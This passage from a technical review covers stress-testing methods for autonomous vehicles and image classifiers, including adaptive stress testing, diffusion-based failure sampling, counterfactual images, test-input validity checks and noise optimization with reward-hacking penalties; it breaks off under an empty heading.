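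*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) achieves the highest crash rate with a hard constraint. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and after each step projects the attacker's actions onto those that would end in a chosen type of collision. It reports crash rates of up to 46.4% on nuScenes and 83.1% on another dataset, nuPlan. These figures can't be compared with CrashDiffuser's because the scenes and planners differ. STRIVE's rate also varies between tests, from 22.7% in *LD-Scene* to 44.7% in the table above.

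### Searching for the most likely failure

In STRIVE, probability is a penalty that competes with the collision term. Adaptive stress testing makes it the goal. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the method looks for the disturbances x₁, x₂, … that maximize

p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …, provided that the run ends in a failure.

A disturbance x can be a sensor error, a gust of wind or another driver's action, and the user must supply its distribution p. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses one disturbance per time step. It receives a reward of log p(x) for each, plus a bonus if the run ends in failure or a penalty for how far the run was from failure if it doesn't.

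Suppose a planner crashes after either one sensor error of five standard deviations or five successive errors of two standard deviations each. With Gaussian errors, the log density drops by 5²/2 = 12.5 in the first case and by 5 × 2²/2 = 10 in the second. The series of small errors is therefore e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely, so the method selects it. The method does not take into account how severe a failure is. Lee and colleagues used it to look for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the results to the system's developers.

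### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

The single most likely failure may be unrepresentative, and optimizers tend to return variations on one crash. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead sample from

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

If one kind of crash is ten times as probable as another, it should appear ten times as often in the sample. The DiFS method starts with random disturbances, records how close each run comes to failure, and trains a diffusion model on the closest runs, such as the worst half. It then uses the model to generate new disturbances and repeats the process with a stricter threshold each time, until the threshold reaches actual failure.

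Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on an autopilot that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, with 1,200 numbers describing the sensor errors in each run. Coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby, was 98.1% for DiFS and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

Proportional sampling can still miss rare kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) had to train a separate model for each arm of an intersection, because crashes with cars from one arm dominated the training data so heavily that a single model overlooked crashes with cars from the other arms.

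*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in the car's perceived position. Random errors caused no crashes in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes followed similar patterns. DiFS caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and resulted from much more probable errors, with an average log density of −1,491 compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing.

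Adaptive stress testing also involves a penalty trade-off. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for runs without a crash from 1,000 to 10,000, the crash rate in training rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log density fell from −2,124 to −5,360. They also found that avoiding four of the nine DiFS crashes would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of, so they attributed only the other five to the planner.

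### How often failures occur

These crash rates, such as 27.4% and 94.6%, are the success rates of searches that deliberately look for crashes, so they don't estimate how often a vehicle would crash on the road. The 2,000 random runs are better evidence of that frequency. None ended in a crash, so the truck's crash rate in that scenario is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues chose as an upper bound from a safety requirement and did not measure on a real truck.

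Sampling failures in proportion to their probability does not by itself give P(failure), because the sample shows only how likely the failures are relative to each other. Delecki and colleagues obtained the true failure probabilities for their test problems from ordinary random runs. This took six million runs for an intersection with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000.

Subset simulation needs fewer runs than direct sampling. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, describes it as splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could be split into four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened: coming within 20 metres, within 10 metres, within 3 metres, and crashing. A thousand runs per step would produce about 100 successes at each, while direct sampling would need a million runs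 to produce 100 crashes. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when many variables describe a scene.

An estimate of crash frequency can only be as accurate as the traffic distribution used to compute it. In futures drawn at random from STRIVE's traffic model, 5.6% of vehicles overlap another vehicle, although the recorded traffic contains no crashes. A crash frequency computed from that model would therefore mostly reflect the model's errors.

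## Image-classifier errors found with diffusion models and other test generators

Anyone who tests a classifier with generated pictures has to keep them realistic and establish their correct labels. Diffusion models help with realism. But no program can reliably determine what a newly generated picture shows, the way a traffic simulator can compute whether two cars have collided, so the correct label still has to come from a person or some other independent check.

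### How guidance changes a denoising step

Many diffusion samplers draw each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian, whose mean μ and covariance Σ a network computes from the current noisy image x_t. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, improved the pictures by steering this process with a classifier. To generate an image of class y, the sampler shifts the mean to

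μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t),

where p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability for y, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and s sets the strength of the guidance.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the unguided Gaussian by the classifier's probability for y. Over a short step, the logarithm of that probability is nearly linear, with slope g. Multiplying a Gaussian of variance σ² by e^(gx) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and its mean moved by σ²g. If a pixel has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.01, and the slope is 3, the new mean is 0.23. The approximation becomes inaccurate where the classifier's output curves sharply.

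With s = 1 and perfect models, a finished image x appears with probability proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). Like COWBOYS, guidance samples from such a product rather than maximising it, so it does not tend to drift towards blank, high-density images. A larger s favours images that the classifier labels with high confidence, but it reduces variety.

### Noisy images and the clean-image estimate

Guidance starts from almost pure noise, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a small network to recognize women in celebrity portraits, then tested it on new portraits with noise added on a 400-step diffusion schedule. Its accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through. At the one-quarter mark, each image is 0.88 times the photograph plus 0.48 times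 the noise, so a person could probably still recognize the face.

The classifier's gradients also became unstable. Vaeth and colleagues took the same portrait at two neighbouring noise levels, with the same noise pattern, and computed

‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖,

where f is the classifier's output. A high value means that the guidance direction changes abruptly between steps, so successive steps partly cancel out. The value was much higher for the ordinary classifier than for one trained on noisy images.

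The standard remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, but *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that this generally rules out ready-made classifiers. Retraining is also unsuitable for testing, because the retrained classifier may make different errors from the one under test.

The alternative is to score a prediction of the clean image. The diffusion network ε_θ estimates the noise in x_t, and solving the noise-mixing equation for the photograph gives

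x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t)) / √(1 − σ_t²).

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1, and σ_t is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575. The classifier scores the predicted clean image, x̂₀, and the chain rule carries the gradient back through the classifier and the diffusion network to the noisy image, x_t. The prediction is much worse early in sampling, when σ_t is close to 1, because the formula multiplies any error in the noise estimate by σ_t / √(1 − σ_t²). This factor is 0.75 in the example but about 10 when σ_t is 0.995.

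Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, found the prediction good enough to guide generation with ordinary networks for classification, face recognition and object detection. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) reports that ready-made classifiers used in this way can match or even surpass classifiers fine-tuned for the task. Vaeth and colleagues are more cautious. In their tests the prediction restored high accuracy, but the gradients were still less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier. Replacing each gradient g with a running average,

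v ← 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g,

closed most of the remaining gap, especially at the lower noise levels. The average starts at zero, so it also keeps the guidance weak during the first steps, when the predicted image is least reliable.

Bansal and colleagues found that when the guidance strength s is too large, the image leaves the manifold faster than the denoiser can correct it. For some complicated objectives, no value of s gave both a realistic image and a good match. They therefore add enough fresh noise after each step to return to the previous noise level, and repeat the step several times. This gives the diffusion model more chances to repair the image before the noise level falls. When they guided Stable Diffusion with CLIP, they repeated each step eight times.

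### Counterfactual images and spurious features

A visual counterfactual is a slightly altered photograph that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. It should look realistic and show which features the classifier associates with that class. A search over pixels usually returns invisible noise instead. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used guidance to avoid this. They add noise to a photograph up to the middle of a 200-step schedule, which preserves much of its layout, and then denoise it with guidance in the direction

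0.1 · u − 0.15 · v.

Here u is the gradient of log p(y | x̂₀), which points towards the target class, and v is the gradient of the distance between x̂₀ and the original photograph. Both are scaled to length 1, so the same two weights worked for every image and classifier, whereas an earlier method needed separate tuning for each image.

With ordinary classifiers, however, the changes were still tiny and meaningless, much like those in adversarial examples, despite the diffusion model and the clean-image prediction. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, robust classifier, trained to resist pixel attacks, whose gradients produce more recognizable features. They project the robust classifier's gradient onto the cone of directions within 30 degrees of the tested classifier's gradient. Any step inside the cone raises the tested classifier's score at no less than 87% of the maximum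 rate, since cos 30° is 0.87.

The picture may therefore reflect the robust classifier as well as the tested one. Gradients with many thousands of coordinates are often nearly perpendicular. When they are, the projected direction is about 0.87 times the tested classifier's unit gradient plus 0.5 times the robust classifier's. Cones of 15 degrees or less often produced no visible features of the target class, so much of what a person sees probably comes from the robust classifier. However, switching between three robust classifiers changed the images only about as much as changing the random seed. This is mildly reassuring, but all three were trained to resist the same kinds of attack and may rely on similar features.

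Twenty people rated 44 sets of images made for a robust classifier, which needed no cone. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the guided images and 48.4% of the images from a direct search over pixels. But they called only 34.7% of the guided images realistic, compared with 24.6% of those from the pixel search.

The counterfactuals were more useful for finding spurious features, which accompany a class in the training photographs without being part of it. Images altered towards "tench", a fish, gained human hands and faces because many of ImageNet's tench photographs show someone holding the fish. Images altered towards "bee" gained flowers but no bee. Images altered towards "tiger cat" gained a tiger's face, and looking at the training photographs for that class confirms that some are mislabelled pictures of tigers, which have their own class.

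The hands in the generated images are weaker evidence about the classifier, because the diffusion model also learned from ImageNet and may have added them itself, as it may have added the grass around a lawn mower. Real photographs give a better test. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) visualized features of a robust classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two people checked the visualizations and identified 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The team then collected web photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird".

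The classifiers labelled images of bird feeders "hummingbird", but ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so any label would have been wrong. Photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence, because the classifiers labelled these "hummingbird" too, although "bee" was available. The cause is in the training data, where a feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

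### Optimizing through the whole sampler

Guidance scores a prediction of the final image and cannot go back to change earlier steps. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, score the finished image and then revise the inputs that produced it. Their search repeats four steps:

1. Run Stable Diffusion with a deterministic DDIM sampler, starting from a random noise vector and a prompt such as "a photograph of a goblet".
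2. Decode the result and compute the objective on the finished image.
3. Carry the gradient back through the decoder and every denoising step to the inputs.
4. Adjust the inputs and generate the image again.

The inputs are the starting noise and two text codes for each denoising step. One code starts as the encoded prompt and the other as an encoded empty prompt, which Stable Diffusion uses as a contrast to strengthen the text's effect. Letting the codes differ between steps gives the search more freedom than rewriting the prompt would. The intermediate values from all the steps don't fit in a graphics card's memory, so the program stores only some of them and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

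In one set of experiments, the search made 15 adjustments with 25 denoising steps each. The step size was 0.00025 for the noise and 0.025 for the text codes. The optimizer, Adam, usually moves each coordinate by no more than about the step size, so the noise vector moved by at most roughly

15 × 0.00025 × √16,384 = 0.48.

A typical noise vector has length 128, so the noise could hardly have left its typical region. Most of the effect probably came from adjusting the text codes. No prior keeps these codes close to the code of a real prompt, although the small number of adjustments limits how far they can move.

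To avoid adversarial patterns, Augustin and colleagues average the objective over 16 random crops of the image, each with a little added noise. This resembles the jitter used in activation maximization. The averaging and the diffusion model together made the robust classifier and its cone projection unnecessary. In a user study, 30 participants judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactuals realistic, compared with 40.4% for the earlier guided method.

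The same search can optimize images to activate a single neuron. Four neurons in one ImageNet classifier all responded to water, but the image optimized for each one showed a different kind of water and barely activated the other three. The images look natural, but they activated their neurons more strongly than any training photograph did, so they are still open to Geirhos and colleagues' objection that an extreme input may reveal little about ordinary behaviour.

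### Images on which two classifiers disagree

To find errors without knowing the correct label in advance, Augustin and colleagues search for images that divide two classifiers, f and g. For a chosen class y, they maximize

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x).

An ordinary photograph of the class might score 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, while an image that only f assigns to the class might score 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The search therefore moves away from typical examples. If the two classifiers confidently give different labels to a picture of one object, at least one is wrong. Both can be wrong, as with a generated image of empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine".

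The most informative comparison was between CLIP and ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet. CLIP can classify images without such training by choosing the class name that most closely matches each image. The search maximized CLIP's probability for a class and minimized ConvNeXt's. Four of the resulting images matched the words in the class name without showing the right object.

| Generated image | CLIP's label | Check on real photographs |
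|---|---|---|
| Waffles | "waffle iron" | Same error, but ConvNeXt shares it for some waffles |
| Stone bridge | "steel arch bridge" | Many photographs confirm it |
| Spoon on a wooden table | "wooden spoon" | Many photographs confirm it |
| The words "space bar" in outer space | "space bar" | Few suitable photographs exist |

The last column is the most important part of the experiment. Augustin and colleagues described each suspected error in words, such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", and used the description to retrieve similar pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. Real photographs produced the same errors, so the errors cannot be mere artifacts of Stable Diffusion or of the search, at least for the bridges and the spoons, where the evidence is plentiful.

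The retrieval does not show how common the errors are. The retrieval tool also uses CLIP to rank photographs, which may favour the ones that CLIP is most likely to mislabel. There is a better measurement for bridges, because ImageNet has a "viaduct" class that covers stone arch bridges. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation photographs as "steel arch bridge". These are clear errors on valid inputs. The waffles and spoons are less clear-cut, because ImageNet has no class for waffles or non-wooden spoons.

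Replacing ConvNeXt with another ImageNet classifier barely changed the errors found, which suggests that the errors come from CLIP. The method cannot find failures involving objects that Stable Diffusion cannot draw. In one attempt to edit a picture to show a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, the initial edit produced a person because Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with a dog. The search then failed to turn the person into a dog.

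### How often generated tests are valid

A researcher can examine four suspected errors by hand, but software testers often want hundreds of test images. Many test generators therefore start from an image with a known label and assume the label is still correct after they change the image.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the risk. They train a GAN and a second network, the inverter, which estimates the latent code of a given image. Starting from that code z′, they try random codes at gradually increasing distances until the classifier's answer changes. In their notation, the search looks for

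z* = arg min ‖z̃ − z′‖, provided that f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x),

where G is the generator. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, and on commercial translation services.

On handwritten digits, the search had to move an average distance of 1.24 to fool a random forest with 90.45% accuracy, and 1.61 to fool LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said the altered digits looked handwritten 88% of the time for the random forest and 71% of the time for LeNet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can turn one digit into another. Because the search must go further to fool a more accurate classifier, a larger share of that classifier's apparent errors may be correct labels for digits that have changed.

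*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) measured the validity of inputs from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the latent code or early layers of a generative model. DeepJanus represents a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

Each generator produced 100 supposed errors on handwritten digits and 100 on photographs of house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus, which could not represent complex photographs, also produced 20 on ImageNet, starting from a pizza. Two of 220 assessors then labelled each image or rejected it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. In each cell below, the first number is the share of images judged valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their original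 label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early generator layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

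Multiplying the two numbers gives the approximate share of reported errors that were genuine. For Sinvad on house numbers, this is 0.90 × 0.09, or about 8%. Most of its images looked like real house numbers, but the 5 had become another digit, so the classifier may well have been right. For DLFuzz, the share is about 48% on the same task and 99% on handwritten digits. DLFuzz changes images only slightly, so labels were probably lost on house numbers partly because the small photographs are hard to read.

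Validity in these results means only that a person can recognize and label the picture, so the apparent advantage of pixel changes over latent ones does not show that they stay on the manifold. A digit covered with faint noise counts as valid, even though the noise takes it off the manifold. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel methods more relevant to security than to ordinary use. Latent methods can produce images that resemble the data well but no longer show the original object.

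Of the two latent methods, Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen during training, while Sinvad adds a random Gaussian value to one latent coordinate at a time without any such limit. Riccio and Tonella think the lack of a limit explains Sinvad's poor results on house numbers and ImageNet. The ImageNet evidence is thin, however, because the assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images, and 6 of those were valid.

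The quality of DeepJanus's test images depends heavily on how it represents them. Curves describe handwritten digits well, but a house number redrawn as curves becomes a black-and-white outline. These outlines were often unrecognizable, and only 9% of the recognizable ones still looked like a 5.

### Automated validity checks

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validity checkers. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training data and reject images that it reconstructs badly. DAIV sets its threshold by comparing the training data with a second, unrelated dataset. SelfOracle uses only the training data and sets a threshold that should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. The checkers accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time.

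People judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way as the 78%. The assessors rejected 95 images. DAIV caught 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, and nearly all of the ones they caught were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, neither program caught any of the images people had rejected.

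DAIV also rejected 65 of the 75 valid handwritten digits from DeepXplore. All the training digits have a plain black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike the training data but still easy to read. On ImageNet, both programs instead accepted every image. A VAE trained on ImageNet's varied photographs learns edges and textures that can reconstruct almost any picture, including a meaningless patchwork of realistic parts. Neither program checks whether the label has changed.

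These weaknesses affect an earlier result. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* and judged an average of 42% of the tests from three generators to be invalid. They argued that invalid tests also inflate coverage, a common measure of how thorough a test suite is. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. In one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36, and adding 100 invalid tests raised the total to 42.

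In ordinary software, an invalid input usually triggers separate code that reports an error. A neural network processes every input with the same neurons, so meaningless images can raise its coverage. Dola and colleagues found that, across eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones 72% of the time. The explanation is convincing, but some of the tests they counted as invalid were probably readable digits. When Riccio and Tonella evaluated DAIV, the validator from Dola and colleagues' work, it accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while people accepted all of them.

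Dola and colleagues' remedy is to add a likelihood penalty, λ times the VAE's probability for the image, to DeepXplore's objective and keep only results above the validity threshold. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. It also cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and judge the results, so these figures do not show that people would find more of the images valid.

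### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher likelihood

A validity check based on likelihood assumes that the model assigns lower likelihood to images unlike its training data. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, like Glow, can assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training data. They chose handwritten digits and house numbers for their experiments partly because models trained on those datasets do not have this problem.

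A Gaussian example shows how the failure can arise. Suppose the training images have 3,072 coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Apart from a constant, each coordinate x contributes −x²/2 to the log density, which averages −0.5 for a training image. For foreign images whose coordinates have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, x² averages 0.25, so the contribution averages −0.125. Over all the coordinates, the foreign images' log density is higher by 0.375 × 3,072 = 1,152, which makes their density about e^1,152 times as high. Yet the model would practically never generate one, because their length is about 28 and the images it typically generates have a length of about 55.

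A simple threshold does work when the model is trained on the narrow data, because the model gives those images an average of −0.5 per coordinate and the wide data an average of −2. House numbers probably resemble the narrow data, since a close-up of a few digits usually contains less detail than a photograph of an animal or a truck. This would explain why Dola and colleagues' check worked when they trained the VAE on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. It also fits Karczewski and colleagues' finding that images with less information have higher likelihoods.

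A typicality check, which rejects images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low, would exclude the narrow images in this example. It might not exclude Sinvad's patchworks on ImageNet, because their edges and textures may be as probable as those of a real photograph.

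## Optimizing the starting noise of an image generator

If a diffusion model's sampler adds no randomness of its own, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the image, so a search can keep the model and prompt fixed and change only the noise. DiG-IN barely changed the noise, and most of its effect probably came from the text codes, but other methods rely entirely on the noise. These methods may return unrealistic results even though the model turns nearly every random draw of noise into a realistic image, because noise chosen by a search is no longer a random draw.

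### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, look for the noise z that maximizes

r(g(z)),

where g is the whole chain of denoising steps and r is the reward, the usual name for the objective in this literature. The search starts from a random draw and runs the same basic loop as DiG-IN, but adjusts only the noise.

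One method uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and optimizes all of this noise together with the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this means optimizing more than 800,000 numbers instead of 16,384. The reward rises faster with the additional numbers to adjust.

Some rewards have no gradient, such as the size of an image file after JPEG compression. A common workaround is to make small random changes to the pixels and measure how the reward changes, but this takes the image off the manifold. Tang and colleagues make small changes to the noise instead, so the reward program only scores images from the generator. Both the compression reward and a score for visual appeal rose much faster than with the pixel method. The pixel method did especially badly on visual appeal, which Tang and colleagues attribute to that score working only on real images.

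Searching over noise does not by itself keep the results near the data. In one toy example, the data fill a ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2, and the reward is highest at (1.4, 1.4), 1.98 from the centre. A search confined to the data would stop at the ring's outer edge, but after 1,000 steps every sample had left the ring.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, the search exploits a flaw in the reward, but the images still look like the generator's ordinary output. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the search returns images that the generator would almost never produce.

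In their main example of out-of-distribution hacking, they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the average value of all pixels. A good result would be a black duck against a bright background. Instead, the duck looked blue after about 20 steps and was white after 50.

This search left the set of images that fit the prompt, but it may have stayed on the much larger manifold of images as a whole, because a white duck is a realistic subject for a photograph. A realism check could therefore pass the picture, and only a comparison with the prompt reveals the error.

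Other searches damage the image itself. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) ran Direct Noise Optimization for 30 steps with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Unnatural noise patterns appeared in the finely textured parts of the image as the score rose.

Limits on the noise can only help with out-of-distribution hacking. Suppose a reward model overrates sunsets. Ordinary random noise already produces some sunsets, so a search can exploit this flaw without using any unusual noise.

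### Testing whether noise is typical

Tang and colleagues attribute out-of-distribution hacking to noise vectors that would almost never occur as random draws. They built two such vectors by hand to show the effect. An all-zero vector produced an image with nothing recognizable. A vector made by drawing a quarter of its entries at random and copying them into the other three quarters also produced a poor image, although its norm is close to that of ordinary noise.

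Their test for unusual noise splits the vector into m short vectors z₁, …, z_m with k coordinates each. For Gaussian noise, the short vectors should average out to nearly zero. Their covariance matrix should be close to the identity matrix I, which means that each coordinate has variance 1 and no correlation with the others. The test measures the departure from each:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

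Standard results in high-dimensional statistics limit the probability that random noise would depart this far:

p₁ = min{1, 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / 2k)}

p₂ = min{1, 2 · exp(−m · a² / 2)}, with a = max{0, √(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m)}

The paper prints "max" in place of the outer "min" in these formulas. This must be a typo, because with "max" neither value could fall below 1, so no noise would ever count as improbable.

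With k = 2, which worked well in their experiments, Stable Diffusion's starting noise splits into 8,192 pairs. For a typical draw, M₁² is about k/m, so the first formula gives 2 · e^(−0.5), or about 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. The table shows the results of both tests for the typical draw and three unusual vectors.

| Noise vector | Length | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random draw | 128 | 1 | 1 |
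| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 2 · e^(−651) |
| Every coordinate 1 | 128 | 2 · e^(−4,096) | Near zero |
| One coordinate 128, the rest 0 | 128 | 1 | 2 · e^(−651) |

The test catches the last two vectors, which projection onto a sphere leaves unchanged.

Because the division into pairs is arbitrary, Tang and colleagues shuffle the coordinates at random, 100 times per step, and average the results. The complete search maximizes

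r(g(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂],

where E is the average over shuffles and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a likelihood penalty on the code, this one does not pull typical noise towards zero.

However, shuffling makes the penalty, averaged over all possible shuffles, exactly the same for a vector and any rearrangement of its coordinates. This is a drawback because the diffusion model receives the numbers as a grid in which their arrangement matters. For example, sorting a random draw from lowest to highest gives a smooth ramp that looks nothing like noise, but the average penalty stays the same.

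Tang and colleagues report that their test also flagged the repeated vector. The test was probably responding to the vector's mean and variance rather than to the repetition itself. When a vector has only a quarter as many independent values, its mean and variance differ from 0 and 1 by about twice as much as usual.

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) raises a related objection, that earlier penalties miss the spatial and spectral properties of Gaussian noise. A power spectrum measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present. All frequencies are about equally strong in Gaussian noise, whereas the sorted ramp consists mostly of low ones. The paper's penalty checks both the spectrum and the distribution of values. In a test that optimized animal pictures for visual appeal, it gave better results than Tang and colleagues' penalty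 at every step, including on two reward models that the search had not used. This is consistent with the objection, though the new penalty's inventors made the comparison themselves.

### Results with and without the penalty

To provoke out-of-distribution hacking, Tang and colleagues chose rewards that conflicted with the prompts. They rewarded brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken", using 1,000 random seeds per setting. They then used CLIP and a second model to measure how well the pictures matched their prompts.

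The penalty slowed the search slightly but kept the images much closer to their prompts throughout. In pairs of example images with almost the same brightness or darkness, the animal was more likely to have the right colour in the penalized image. Matching the pairs is useful because any method can avoid reward hacking by barely raising the reward. Some of the penalized images had purely dark or bright backgrounds, an effect that had previously required retraining the model.

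The penalty made less difference with three rewards trained on human judgments: PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score for visual appeal. Without the penalty, the noise became improbable much more slowly than in the brightness test. Tang and colleagues think this is because the aesthetic score is low for out-of-distribution images. When they optimized the aesthetic score, the penalty kept the other two scores from falling and had little effect on the speed of optimization.

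With the penalty, the longest runs raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 8.59. Picking the best of the random images generated in ten minutes gave only 6.53. The gap is impressive if the score is accurate for the new images, but it also shows how far the search has moved from what the generator normally produces.

The strength γ trades off raising the reward against preventing reward hacking. Tang and colleagues used 1 for brightness and 0.1 for the human-trained rewards, and recommend tuning it on a few samples for each reward and prompt.

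### MIRA and the drift of the image

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that constraining the noise is not enough. In one of their examples, a search for a more attractive picture of a fly used Tang and colleagues' penalty but still reached a high aesthetic score with a picture that contained no fly. They instead penalize changes in the distribution of output images.

Part of their argument is a proof that two similar noise vectors can lead to very different image distributions. It replaces the diffusion model with a simple process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ². After many steps with θ above 1, the divergence between the outputs from starting values z₁ and z₂ is close to

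(θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · ‖z₁ − z₂‖².

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, the divergence is about 0.001 for θ = 1.1 and about 50 for θ = 100. So no single limit on the distance between starting values is safe for every model. For any given model, though, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other.

The proof also does not apply to Tang and colleagues' penalty, because that penalty does not keep the noise close to its starting point. Two independent random draws for Stable Diffusion are typically about 181 apart (128 × √2). Both are typical, so neither incurs a penalty, yet they usually produce quite different pictures. A better objection is that the penalty checks only a few statistics, so a search can find noise that passes but still produces a bad image.

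#### How MIRA estimates drift

MIRA minimizes

−r + β · KL(p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀)),

where z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimized noise and x₀ is the finished image. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Nobody can compute it directly for large images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with

Σ σ_t² · (‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²).

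Here, s is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which a partly denoised image x_t becomes more probable, and σ_t² is the variance at step t. The program runs the sampler once from the original noise and stores the total of σ_t²‖s‖². After each change to the noise, it recomputes the total and subtracts it from the stored one.

The first step of the derivation is sound, because the divergence between final images cannot exceed the divergence between whole denoising paths. The next step replaces log probabilities with squared lengths, which discards most of the information about the images. Two very different images can have the same total squared length and so incur no penalty. The difference between totals can also be negative, in which case raising the new total further improves the search objective.

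The experiments have a more basic problem. Zhai and colleagues optimize the noise at every step, as Tang and colleagues do, so each complete set of noise vectors produces exactly one image. The true KL divergence between two different fixed images is infinite. MIRA's estimate is therefore best regarded as a rule of thumb, to be judged by its results. Zhai and colleagues leave the accuracy of the approximation to future work.

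#### How people and models judged the images

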